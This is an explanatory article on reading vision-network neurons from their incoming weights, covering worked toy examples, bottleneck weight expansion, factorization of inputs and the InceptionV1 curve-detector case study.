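# Reading a neuron's implementation from its incoming weights in vision networks

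## What does it mean to read a neuron's implementation from its weights?

Reading a neuron's implementation means working out from its incoming weights which earlier features raise its response, which lower it, and at which positions in the image. A convolutional neural network processes images through a stack of layers, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the outputs of neurons in the layer before it. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and after that they stay fixed. Because the weights are a neuron's only connection to the earlier layer, anyone who knows what the earlier neurons respond to can, in principle, read its implementation. The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks into algorithms that a person can follow. In vision, most of the detailed work concerns one image classifier, InceptionV1.

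### The sum a neuron computes

An image enters the network as a grid with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. Every convolutional layer produces another grid, usually coarser, with one number per neuron at each position. A neuron (also called a "unit" or "channel") applies the same weights at every position, so it responds to a curve in the top left corner the same way it responds to that curve at the bottom right. The number it produces at a position is its activation there.

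For neuron *j* at position *p*, the computation has two steps:

z_j(p) = b_j + Σ_i Σ_d W[d, i, j] · a_i(p + d)

a_j(p) = max(0, z_j(p))

The index *i* runs over the channels of the previous layer, and *d* runs over the offsets that the neuron's window covers, nine for a 3x3 convolution and twenty-five for a 5x5. The term a_i(p + d) is the activation of channel *i* at offset *d* from position *p*, W holds the weights, and b_j is the bias, a constant that acts as a threshold when it is negative. The result z_j(p) is the pre-activation. The second step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero.

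Because of that second step, activations in the hidden layers never fall below zero, and this makes the signs easy to interpret. A positive weight at some offset means that activity of channel *i* at that offset raises the pre-activation; the connection is excitatory. A negative weight means that the same activity lowers it, so the connection is inhibitory. With a weight near zero, the neuron is close to indifferent to that channel at that place. Indifference and inhibition are worth keeping apart, since an inhibitory weight makes the earlier feature count as evidence against the later one. (The first layer is an exception to the simple rule, because its inputs are pixel values with the mean subtracted, which can be negative.)

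A small invented example shows how far this gets you. Suppose a layer has two channels. Channel L fires where the image goes from dark to bright, moving left to right, which happens at the left edge of a bright object. Channel R fires where it goes from bright to dark. A neuron in the next layer has a 3x3 window, a bias of −4, and these weights, identical in all three rows:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
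|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from L | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weights from R | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The neuron is a detector for bright vertical bars. Let every active input have the value 1, and compare some patches:

| Patch | Sum from L | Sum from R | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright bar: L fires down the left column, R down the right | +3 | +3 | 2 | 2 |
| The same bar with one piece of its right edge missing | +3 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
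| A left edge with nothing to its right | +3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A dark gap: R fires on the left, L on the right | −3 | −3 | −10 | 0 |
| Two thin stripes: L and R both fire in both outer columns | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The bias makes the neuron compute an AND here, because one edge alone is not enough to overcome it. The negative weights matter in the last row. If they were zero, the two stripes would give 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, the same as a proper bar, and the neuron's output would not distinguish them. The dark gap would fail to activate the neuron either way. Someone with only the weights, the bias and the meanings of L and R could have predicted the whole output column without running the network, but without those meanings they would see a tidy pattern of ones and not know what it detected.

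### Response, construction and use

We can ask what a neuron responds to, how the network computes that response, and what later neurons use it for. Experiments with images give evidence about the first question, incoming weights about the second, and outgoing weights about the third. The answers should be consistent, but treating evidence for one as evidence for another causes a good deal of confusion.

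*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) separates how neurons respond from how they are implemented in its seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves. Four concern responses: images optimized to excite the neurons contain curves, the photographs that excite them most contain curves, synthetic curves excite them as expected, and rotating a photograph makes the neuron for one orientation stop firing as the neuron for the next starts. The fifth reads a curve-detecting algorithm off the incoming weights. The sixth looks at the later neurons that rely on the curve neurons and finds detectors for circles and spirals, which should require curves. For the seventh, Olah and colleagues set the weights of a fresh network by hand and got similar behaviour. They acknowledged that the curve neurons also have many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, so the fifth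 argument does not fully account for the weights.

Why bother with construction, if experiments can establish the response? One reason is that experiments only cover the images somebody tried. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and no test set comes near to covering them. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the position to that of a programmer with an unfamiliar program, who cannot try every input either but can read the code, which is finite. A possible objection is that only realistic images matter, and those are a tiny fraction of all pixel grids. Olah, who says he was once invested in that approach himself, answers that the realistic ones still vary in far too many ways, since any object might enter any photograph from any side. This seems right to me as far as it goes,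 though it shows only that the weights contain the answer. Whether a person can get it out of them is a separate matter.</thinking>### Weights, activations and attributions

Published pictures of a network's insides may show weights, activations or attributions. A weight is part of the network and stays the same for every image. An activation is one neuron's output for one image. An attribution is also specific to one image, and it divides responsibility for a particular output among the inputs that led to it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) defines attribution as the study of which part of an example makes the network activate as it does.

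The bar detector's weights are the ones and minus ones in the first table, its activations are the output column of the second, and the sums from L and R are a simple kind of attribution, weight times activation added up by channel. In the row with the two stripes, L fires at six positions and has a non-zero weight at each, but its attribution is zero because the excitation on the left and the inhibition on the right cancel. An attribution map for that image would suggest that L is irrelevant to the neuron, although the weights show that it is half of the mechanism.

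Working from weights also has the practical advantage of needing no dataset. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, divides interpretability methods into activation-based and weight-based ones, and points out that activation-based methods need a large dataset to collect activations from. However, a weight gives only the effect an earlier neuron would have if it fired, not how often or how strongly it fires.

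### InceptionV1

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet. An ensemble of seven versions won that year's ImageNet classification challenge, with the correct label missing from its five best guesses for 6.67% of the test images. The training set held about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Many of the labels are dog breeds, which helps explain why so many of the network's neurons relate to fur, snouts and ears.

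The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights, counted along its depth. It begins with three ordinary convolutions, which the interpretability literature labels conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine "Inception modules" follow, from mixed3a to mixed5b. Within a module the input goes through four branches side by side:

- a 1x1 convolution, which combines channels at a single position
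- a 1x1 convolution and then a 3x3
- a 1x1 convolution and then a 5x5
- a max-pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and then a 1x1 convolution

The module stacks the outputs of the four branches into one list of channels. In mixed3b, the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, for a total of 480. A label such as 3b:379 identifies a channel by its layer and number.

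The 1x1 convolutions before the larger ones are bottlenecks that save computation. In mixed3b, the 5x5 branch first reduces 256 channels to 32. Researchers usually multiply the two layers' weights together and read the resulting weights from the 256 channels directly, although this ignores the ReLU in between. This gives each neuron in the branch 25 × 256 = 6,400 incoming weights, compared with 18 for the bar detector.

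InceptionV1 is small and old by current standards, and its small size is much of its appeal. An article in Distill, the online journal that published most of the case studies, estimated that the network has around 10,000 neurons and proposed that a group of people could go through them one by one.

### Giving the neurons names

We could read the bar detector's weights because we already knew what L and R meant. In a trained network, researchers have to find the meanings first. Olah's 2022 note illustrates this with the statement y = x + 5, which is meaningless until one knows what x and y are. Researchers mainly use two tools to find these meanings.

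Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases it, and repeats. Without further constraints, this tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the neuron but resembles nothing in a photograph. Practitioners therefore penalize such patterns, or jitter, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step so that only structure robust to these changes survives. Everything in the finished image is there because it increased the neuron's activation, so the method provides causal evidence of what activates the neuron.

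Dataset examples are real photographs that excite the neuron, ideally at several levels of strength. They show how the neuron behaves on ordinary images and can reveal a second, unrelated cause of firing. However, they make it hard to tell which of several features that occur together excites the neuron. The photographs that most excite neuron 4b:409 show dog heads, but Olah asks in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* how one would know that it isn't detecting snouts, or some fur that grows only on heads. The feature visualization contains eyes, snout and fur in a head-like arrangement, which suggests that the neuron detects the whole dog head.

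A single optimized image can also mislead. The one for neuron 4a:143 has eyes and downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several optimized images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upward, so fur texture became the better guess. The photographs supported this guess, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Some neurons can't be described by a single name. For example, 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and they are a serious difficulty for reading weights.

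A name from either tool is shorthand, and an interpretation of a weight can be no better than the names of the two neurons it connects. In the same talk, Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers.

### Where the approach came from

Researchers have long displayed first-layer weights as pictures. Those weights attach directly to red, green and blue, so each neuron's weights already form a small colour image. In deeper layers, one must first work out what the inputs mean. A university lecture by Lee (2022) still teaches that first-layer filters can be examined directly, while later layers require methods that project activations back to the pixels.

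*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) mentions researchers who reasoned by hand about the weights of toy networks, and many who reported aggregate statistics. But as far as Voss and colleagues knew, nobody before their project had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

That project goes back to 2018, when Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights and built tools for it. Gabriel Goh worked out the mechanisms of several more neurons, Nick Cammarata took on larger circuits and the curve detectors, and Ludwig Schubert analysed the neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. All of them were at OpenAI when *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020. The essay made three claims, which its authors called speculative:

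1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer, of which a single neuron is the simplest case.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which are subgraphs of the network, and people can study and understand these rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

Reading weights depends on the first two claims. The third, universality, determines how much we can learn about other networks from reading one. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for it. They had found curve detectors and a few other low-level features in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1. They also said that circuits research could survive without universality.

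The first claim met scepticism from the start, partly from researchers who held that vision networks respond mainly to texture and that neurons that seemed meaningful had been misread. Later work has kept the idea of features but no longer ties them to single neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. These revealed curve detectors that cannot be seen by inspecting neurons one at a time. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the curve neurons all read from one continuous curve-shaped structure in activation space, with each neuron covering a range of orientations. What the weights of InceptionV1 connect therefore depends on which of these views is right.

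## How is a hidden layer's weight tensor made readable?

The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, or tensor. Two dimensions give the offset within the window, one gives the input channel, and one gives the output neuron. For the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, once the bottleneck has been multiplied out, the array holds 25 × 256 × 96 = 614,400 numbers. Voss and colleagues point out that neuroscientists who map the wiring of a brain have less information, because they learn which cells connect but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

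*Visualizing Weights* gives three reasons why a printout of a hidden layer's weights would be useless. Hidden channels, unlike red or green ones, have no evident meaning. Two neurons may interact meaningfully even if they aren't in adjacent layers. There are also far more weights than anyone can look at. The solution is to divide the tensor into pieces small enough to draw, and to label each piece's input and output with pictures of features.

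### Choosing the inputs

Start with one output neuron *j*. Each input channel *i* connects to it through a small grid of weights, one per offset. To rank the inputs, researchers usually take the L2 norm of that grid, which is the square root of its summed squares:

‖W[·, i, j]‖ = √( Σ_d W[d, i, j]² )

Researchers then draw the highest-ranked inputs. The published diagrams for InceptionV1's first five layers show the top fifty. Inputs are ranked by the norm of their weights, which squares each weight before adding, because excitatory and inhibitory weights would cancel in a plain sum. For instance, channel L's weights in the bar detector add up to zero, but their norm is √6, about 2.4.

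The same measure can also help find which later neurons rely on a family of earlier ones. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the norm of their weights from a whole family in mixed3a.

Ranking inputs by the L2 norm of their weights favours concentrated weights. An input with a single weight of 1 has the same norm as an input with twenty-five weights of 0.2. If both inputs have an activation of 1 at every position, the first adds 1 to the pre-activation and the second adds 5. A texture detector with small, even weights across the whole window can therefore rank too low for its effect on the neuron.

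A long tail of small weights also falls below the cut-off, and Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much these weights matter. One way to avoid this problem is to train networks without such a tail. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this with models of Python code in which most weights are zero, but InceptionV1 wasn't trained that way.

### Labels and signed maps

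The diagrams label each input and output neuron with its feature visualization, because words would often be too coarse. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) notes that the network has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ in the ear's droopiness, length and surroundings. English has no separate nouns for these, but pictures can show the differences. That article used pictures to make sense of activations, and many of the techniques for weights are adapted from it.

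Fixing the input and output leaves a two-dimensional grid of weights. Researchers draw it as a map, with one colour for positive weights, another for negative ones, and stronger shades for larger values. The middle cell represents the neuron's own position. A strong positive cell at the upper left means that the input feature raises the neuron's response when it appears up and to the left of that position, anywhere in the image. The cells are coarser than pixels because each is a position in the earlier layer's grid, and the input neuron there has its own receptive field.

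Neurons in the pooling branch have only one weight per input channel, so the diagrams repeat it across the whole neighbourhood that the pooling step covers. The repeated weight means that an input has the same effect anywhere in that neighbourhood. If the input channel fires at all nine positions, only the strongest activation counts, whereas in an ordinary map the contributions from all nine would add up.

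Several maps side by side form a "small multiple", a row of small charts in the same format. *Visualizing Weights* shows one for 3b:342. If two families of neurons interact, the maps can form a grid, with a row for each input and a column for each output.

Comparing maps across a family of neurons helps guard against seeing patterns in noise. Suppose the bar detector has a counterpart for horizontal bars, built from a channel T that fires at the top edges of bright objects and a channel B that fires at the bottom edges. Its weights from T should be +1 along the top row and −1 along the bottom row, which is L's map after a quarter turn. A single map of nine weights could look orderly by chance, but chance is a poor explanation if the same pattern rotates with the preferred orientation across a dozen neurons. Olah and colleagues found this kind of rotation in the weights of the curve detectors.

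### Multiplying through a bottleneck

The bottlenecks before InceptionV1's larger convolutions compress so much that their channels are often polysemantic. Labeling these channels would be of little help, so it is usually better to skip the bottlenecks.

Write U for the weights of the 1x1 convolution and V for those of the larger one. Bottleneck channel *k* and output neuron *j* then compute:

h_k(p) = max(0, c_k + Σ_i U[i, k] · a_i(p))

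z_j(p) = b_j + Σ_d Σ_k V[d, k, j] · h_k(p + d)

Here c_k is the bias of the bottleneck channel. If we drop the max in the first line and substitute it into the second, the weight from input *i* to neuron *j* at offset *d* becomes

E[d, i, j] = Σ_k U[i, k] · V[d, k, j]

The expanded weight from *i* to *j* is the sum of the weights of all routes between them through the bottleneck. Each bottleneck channel provides one route, whose weight is found by multiplying the weights of its two steps. The biases combine into a single constant.

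For a small case, put a bottleneck of two channels, with biases of zero, in front of the bar detector. The first channel adds L and R, so it fires at an edge of either kind. The second copies L. The neuron has these weights, again identical in all three rows:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from h₁ = L + R | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Weights from h₂ = L | +2 | 0 | −2 |

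Read directly, these weights look odd because edges on the left inhibit the neuron, except that some of them excite it twice as much. Expansion recovers the bar detector's original weights. In the left column, the weight from L is 1 × (−1) + 1 × (+2) = +1, and the weight from R is 1 × (−1) + 0 × (+2) = −1. In the right column, both signs flip.

The formula ignores the ReLU on the bottleneck channels. In the example this does no harm, because L and R are never negative and neither are their weights into the bottleneck, so the sum there never falls below zero and the ReLU has nothing to remove. Now replace the two channels with one, h = L − R, and let the neuron read it with weights +1, 0 and −1. The expanded weights are exactly the same as before. The behaviour isn't, because wherever R fires alone the bottleneck sum is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0. With the bias of −4, the pre-activations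 are:

| Patch | Predicted from expanded weights | Actual, two-channel bottleneck | Actual, one-channel bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright bar | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A left edge with nothing to its right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A dark gap | −10 | −10 | −7 |
| Two thin stripes | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The neuron behind the one-channel bottleneck gives the same value for a bar as for a lone left edge, and no choice of bias would separate the two, so it cannot detect bars. Someone with only the expanded weights could not tell this neuron from the working one, but checking the signs in U would show where those weights might mislead. The neuron's own ReLU does not cause this problem, because the weights describe its pre-activation.

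Schubert and colleagues concede that removing the non-linearities does not approximate the network's behaviour very well. They defend it as a guide to counterfactual influence, meaning the effect that the neurons in between would have had on the later one if they had fired. In that sense, the expanded weights of the one-channel version are still informative. They correctly give R's effect when L fires strongly enough to keep the bottleneck active, but not when R fires alone.

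In practice nobody needs to find U and V and multiply them. The derivative of z_j(p) with respect to a_i(p + d) measures how much the pre-activation changes when the input changes slightly, and for the full network it is

∂z_j(p) / ∂a_i(p + d) = Σ_k U[i, k] · V[d, k, j] · s_k(p + d)

where s_k is 1 at positions where bottleneck channel *k* is active and 0 where it is silent. With the ReLU gone, every s_k equals 1. The derivative is then E[d, i, j], whatever the image. The software for training networks computes derivatives anyway, so one backward pass from neuron *j* returns all its expanded weights. Voss and colleagues do it this way, and they put the closest linear operation in place of any other non-linear one. A practical benefit is that the method works on an unfamiliar model without any knowledge of how its code stores the weights.

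The 614,400 numbers in the expanded array for the mixed3b branch come from only 84,992 weights, with 256 × 32 in the bottleneck and 25 × 32 × 96 in the convolution after it. The array has low rank, and Olah and colleagues think it is often useful to treat the two layers as a single low-rank matrix.

### What expansion adds for 3b:208

Expansion can also cross layers whose neurons do have clear meanings. The neuron 3b:208 detects a black-and-white centre. The five neurons in mixed3a with the strongest weights to it all distinguish black and white from colour, so 3b:208 can be read from the adjacent weights as a combination of black-and-white detectors. It is harder to see what image pattern those detectors respond to together, because each map covers only one of them.

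Nearly all the large weights into a black-and-white detector in mixed3a are negative and come from colour features in conv2d2, so the detector fires when none of those colours is present. If 3b:208 gives the detector a positive weight at the centre, the product of the weights along the route from a colour feature to 3b:208 is negative, so colour at the centre inhibits 3b:208. The expanded weight is the sum of these products over all routes. In a hypothetical example, three intermediate neurons each have a weight of −0.5 from the same colour channel, and each excites 3b:208 at the centre with a weight of +1. Each route contributes −0.5, so the expanded weight is −1.5.

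Voss and colleagues expanded the weights of 3b:208 back to conv2d2 and displayed the eighteen largest. Together, these weights show a neuron that responds to the absence of colour in the centre. This description refers to colours and places instead of the intermediate detectors, and it is simpler than the list it replaces.

This expansion also ignores more ReLUs than a bottleneck expansion does, including the one on the mixed3a neurons. That ReLU matters here because once a little colour has silenced a black-and-white detector, more colour can't lower its output further, even though the inhibition calculated from the expanded weights keeps growing. The expanded weights therefore show well which colours matter and where, but are a poor guide to how much. The errors can be worse when a later neuron draws on intermediate neurons with opposite preferences, because their effects can cancel in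 the sum.

Weights expanded across several layers tend to form smooth maps, with rounded lobes of excitation and inhibition that resemble electron orbitals. *Visualizing Weights* shows this for the weights from conv2d1 to 3b:268 and describes it as typical, but offers no interpretation. Some of the smoothness may come from arithmetic alone. Two successive windows, each three cells wide, jointly cover five offsets, with 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to them respectively. Sums therefore tend to be larger near the middle, and neighbouring offsets share many of their routes.

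### Sorting the inputs into groups

Even after the selection, a neuron may have dozens of maps, and many of them look alike. One-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) sorts the inputs into a few groups that share a spatial pattern. Arrange the neuron's weights in a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per offset, then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

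W[d, i, j] ≈ Σ_r C[i, r] · S[r, d, j], with every C[i, r] ≥ 0

C[i, r] is the degree to which channel *i* belongs to group *r*, and S[r, ·, j] is the spatial pattern of excitation and inhibition from that group to neuron *j*. Standard NMF allows no negative numbers, so it cannot represent inhibition. The one-sided version that Schubert and colleagues use requires only C to be non-negative and lets S take either sign.

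Consider a neuron with four inputs and a window three cells wide. Two inputs detect left edges and two detect right edges:

| Input channel | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| L₂ | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| R₁ | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| R₂ | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Two groups reproduce the matrix exactly. One has the pattern (+1, 0, −1) and contains L₁ with membership 1 and L₂ with membership 2. The other has the pattern (−1, 0, +1) and contains R₁ with membership 1 and R₂ with membership 3.

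If memberships could be negative, a single group would be enough, with L₁, L₂, R₁ and R₂ belonging to it to the degrees 1, 2, −1 and −3, but it would be harder to understand. Activations never drop below zero, so no image can give the right-edge neuron R₂ an activation of −3. With non-negative memberships, each group is a set of neurons that an image could excite together, so feature visualization can produce a picture of the group as it does for a single neuron.

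The method also extends to a family of neurons. Placing the columns for several output neurons side by side and factorizing them together produces one set of groups shared by all the neurons, with separate spatial patterns for each. Schubert and colleagues applied this to six detectors and recovered two groups, one for high-frequency and one for low-frequency texture.

For a first look at an unfamiliar layer, Voss and colleagues reduce the input channels to three groups and show them as red, green and blue, which turns each neuron's weights into a small colour picture. They did this for ten neurons in the 5x5 branch of mixed4d and got orderly spatial shapes. The pictures are a quick check that training has produced some structure, and they make the horizontal bands in the last layers of some networks easy to spot, but they don't show what any neuron detects.

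One drawback of factorization is that it groups channels by where they excite and inhibit, regardless of what they detect. For example, a boundary detector is excited equally by a change from coarse to fine texture and a change from fine to coarse. The basic method puts the channels that detect these two changes into one group, which is then polysemantic even if each channel in it has a clear meaning.

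A group also can't be treated as one big neuron, because the network applies the ReLU to each member separately. If two members have pre-activations of −3 and +2, the network passes on 0 and 2, for a total of 2. Applying the ReLU to their sum, −1, would give 0 instead. Tracing a group further back therefore requires returning to its individual members.

The third drawback is that factorizing neurons one at a time gives each neuron its own groups, which need not correspond to those of another neuron. This makes it harder to assemble a larger picture, because the researcher must convert the groups back into neurons to describe them in a common vocabulary.

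The factorization may not be unique. The four-channel matrix above also factorizes exactly into a group of L₁ and L₂ with the pattern (+2, 0, −2) and a group of all four channels, with memberships 1, 2, 1 and 3 and the pattern (−1, 0, +1). Both factorizations meet the non-negativity condition, but only the earlier one separates left edges from right edges. A neat grouping therefore needs evidence from outside the factorization, such as a test of what the group responds to.

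### One picture for each position

The maps show the weights from one input channel at every position, but one can also look at the weights from all the input channels at a single position. At offset *d*, the weights into neuron *j* form a list with one number per input channel, which is a direction in the earlier layer's activation space. Feature visualization works for any direction, so it can generate an image of what excites the neuron at that position, with all the input channels combined. A 5x5 window gives twenty-five such images, arranged in a square.

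The result for a car detector in *Visualizing Weights* is easy to read, with window features filling the upper part of the grid and wheel features the lower part. Olah and colleagues describe the same arrangement in a car neuron in mixed4c. To see this in signed maps, a reader would first have to find the window and wheel detectors among several hundred inputs and then compare where each of them excites the neuron.

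The overview loses some detail. If the weights at one position favour two unrelated things, as happens with polysemantic neurons, a single optimized image can't represent both properly. Inhibition is also hard to see, because the optimization avoids features with negative weights, but features with weights near zero may be missing from the image too. A car neuron inhibited by fur above the wheels could produce much the same grid as one unaffected by it. The signed map from a fur detector would distinguish them.

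## How does InceptionV1 build a curve detector?

Ten neurons in mixed3b respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their co-workers at OpenAI first guessed that understanding them would take a week, but spent months on them. They chose curves for practical reasons. Few people doubt that vision networks contain edge detectors, and curve detectors are only slightly more complex. A program can draw curves of any size and angle, which makes controlled experiments easy. Mixed3b is also early enough in the network that a person can trace every connection back to the image.

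### What the ten neurons respond to

The group first established what the neurons do, so that they knew what behaviour the weights had to explain. Calling the neurons curve detectors involves four claims: curves themselves make them fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; they respond to curves of many radii, colours and textures; they have no unrelated second function; and together the ten cover every orientation. Most of the detailed evidence concerns one of them, 3b:379.

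Over the ImageNet photographs, the pre-activation of 3b:379 averages about −200, and it rises above zero in only 11% of cases. Within that 11%, the probability falls off exponentially as the activation grows, so strong firing is very rare. Photographs sampled at random from different levels of pre-activation look quite different from one another:

| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | Typical content |
|---|---|
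| Strongly positive | A curve close to the neuron's preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | An imperfect curve, for instance too flat or somewhat off-orientation |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs at all, or a curve about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | A curve more than 45 degrees off |

The bottom row is the most useful for reading the weights. Curves at the wrong orientation push the neuron further below zero than images without curves do, so some of its incoming weights should be inhibitory and come from neurons that respond to those curves.

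Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 are of clocks, so it might detect clocks. To check this, the group computed the attribution to each mixed3a neuron and used feature visualization to turn the result into a picture. The picture showed the curve in the photograph.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He drew the same number from each band of 100 units of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and "opposing" curves, which were more than 45 degrees off. The labels matched the activations well. However, if we weight images by how often they occur, most of those he labelled as curves fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all.

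The group put this down to the rarity of clear curves combined with labelling errors. The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. If a million patches leave the neuron silent, and the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of them, he has added 10,000 false curves, which could easily outnumber the real ones that make it fire strongly. A better measure weights each level of activation by its size:

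E[a] = Σ a · P(a)

Each term a · P(a) is the contribution of one activation level to the neuron's average output. Inputs that don't activate the neuron contribute nothing, and rare strong activations count for more than their frequency alone would suggest. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

That leaves 45% for images labelled as something else. The group attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Cammarata had begun to see after-images from staring at so many curves and no longer trusted his judgement of faint ones, and the attribution pictures showed faint curves that he had missed. This explanation is plausible, but the pictures aren't an independent check on the labels. They show the mixed3a features with large weights to 3b:379, and many of those features are themselves lines and curves, so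 curves will appear in the pictures fairly easily. The 55% is stronger evidence that the neuron mainly detects curves than that it detects only curves.

Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem. The group wrote a program that renders a curve at any orientation and curvature, and the best drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Filling in the shape or changing its colours made little difference. The responses form a triangle when plotted against orientation and curvature, because strongly curved lines excite a neuron over a wider range of orientations. The range is wider because a tight arc turns through more directions than a shallow one, up to a full circle, which contains them all.

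Thin streaks run through the triangle. A barely visible change in the drawing sometimes moves the response by several standard deviations. The group therefore called the neurons fragile, and found the same weakness as early as the edge detectors in conv2d1. Any description of the neurons in terms of clean shapes will miss part of what they do.

A curve neuron's responses to angles made of two straight lines give a first hint of how it is built. The neuron fires weakly when either arm of the angle is tangent to its preferred curve, and most strongly when both arms are nearly tangent. Its response rises further as the corner is rounded off. A neuron that added up short pieces of curve would behave this way, because a single straight arm supplies a few of the pieces.

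The fourth claim, about covering every orientation, needs some qualification because the ten preferred orientations leave two wide gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations help fill these gaps, as do the extra curve features that sparse autoencoders recover in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

### From pixels to small curves

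InceptionV1 starts building a curve detector in conv2d0 with Gabor filters, small striped patterns of weights that respond to an edge at a particular angle. Their response depends on which side of the edge is dark. These filters nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, so if one filter's pre-activation is x, its partner's is −x, ignoring biases.

Conv2d1 is a 1x1 convolution. Its "complex Gabor" neurons have positive weights from both members of a pair, which gives

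max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

These neurons respond the same way whichever side of the edge is dark. They also take input from filters with similar angles and slightly different edge positions, so they tolerate small shifts. As a result, they respond to any edge near a particular angle and position.

Conv2d2 has a 3x3 window, so it can detect spatial arrangements of edges. About a quarter of its neurons detect lines. It also contains the network's earliest curve neurons, which are built from short straight segments and still fire moderately at incomplete versions of their shape. The group distinguished two kinds of these curve neurons. "Concentric curves" respond best to several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii, and the group thinks they help later neurons tolerate a wide range of radii. "Combed edges" respond both to curves and to a line with several shorter lines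 sticking out of it at right angles.

Both kinds have what the group called "echoes". A neuron that responds to arches, for instance, also responds weakly to bowls, which are arches rotated 180 degrees. One possible reason, inferred from the ingredients, is that the middles of arches and bowls are both roughly horizontal, so a horizontal edge detector can't distinguish them. Only the outer parts bend in different directions, and they don't bend very far in a window three cells wide.

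In mixed3a, plain curve detectors appear that no longer require nested curves. They look much like the ones in mixed3b, but they still have echoes, which the mixed3b neurons lack. In mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, the curve neurons are better understood as detectors of particular things. For example, the photographs that excite neuron 4a:406 show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, though the neuron seems at first to respond to upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles.

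### The weights from early curves to later ones

The largest weights into the mixed3b curve detectors come from mixed3a neurons that detect curves and lines. The neuron 3b:379 is in the 5x5 branch, so each early curve detector connects to it through a map of twenty-five expanded weights.

For an early detector with the same orientation, the map has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. *Zoom In* interprets this as a check for a "tangent curve" at each point, where a small curve running along the large one adds to the response. For an early detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

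It may seem odd that one early detector can serve the whole band, since a curve keeps changing direction. But the curves in question are large compared with the window. Their radius is around 60 pixels, and neighbouring cells in this part of the network are 8 pixels apart, so the outermost cells of a 5x5 window are 32 pixels apart. Over that distance a circle of radius 60 turns through

2 · arcsin(16 / 60) ≈ 31 degrees

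which is only about 15 degrees either way from the middle. An early detector that tolerates such a deviation will fire all along the curve. An early detector turned slightly to one side should match one end of the curve better than the other, and Olah and colleagues often found larger positive weights at the end where it does.

The whole pattern fits into one line. Let α be the early detector's orientation and β the later one's, and let φ(d) be the angle through which the large curve has turned by the time it reaches offset *d*. Then, roughly,

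W[d, α, β] ≈ c(d, β) · s(α − β − φ(d))

Here c(d, β) is large where the curve passes through cell *d* and close to zero elsewhere. The function s is positive when the two directions nearly agree and negative when they are far apart. The formula summarizes the verbal description and is not fitted to the actual weights. In it, rotating the window and both detectors together leaves the weight unchanged, so one explanation covers all ten neurons. The same kind of symmetry appears in many other neuron families.

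Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show the pattern most clearly in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. They drew the weights from each early curve detector to each later one for four orientations, 90 degrees apart. The four maps between matching orientations are excitatory and the others are inhibitory, and the band of weights turns with the orientation. They say they picked these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the display is a best case. *Visualizing Weights* has a grid for a wider variety of curve detectors.

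### How inhibition could remove the echo

The mixed3a detectors have echoes and the mixed3b detectors don't, so something between the two layers removes them. The negative weights from opposite orientations would have this effect, but this explanation is an inference from two separate findings, the disappearance of the echoes and the signs of the weights.

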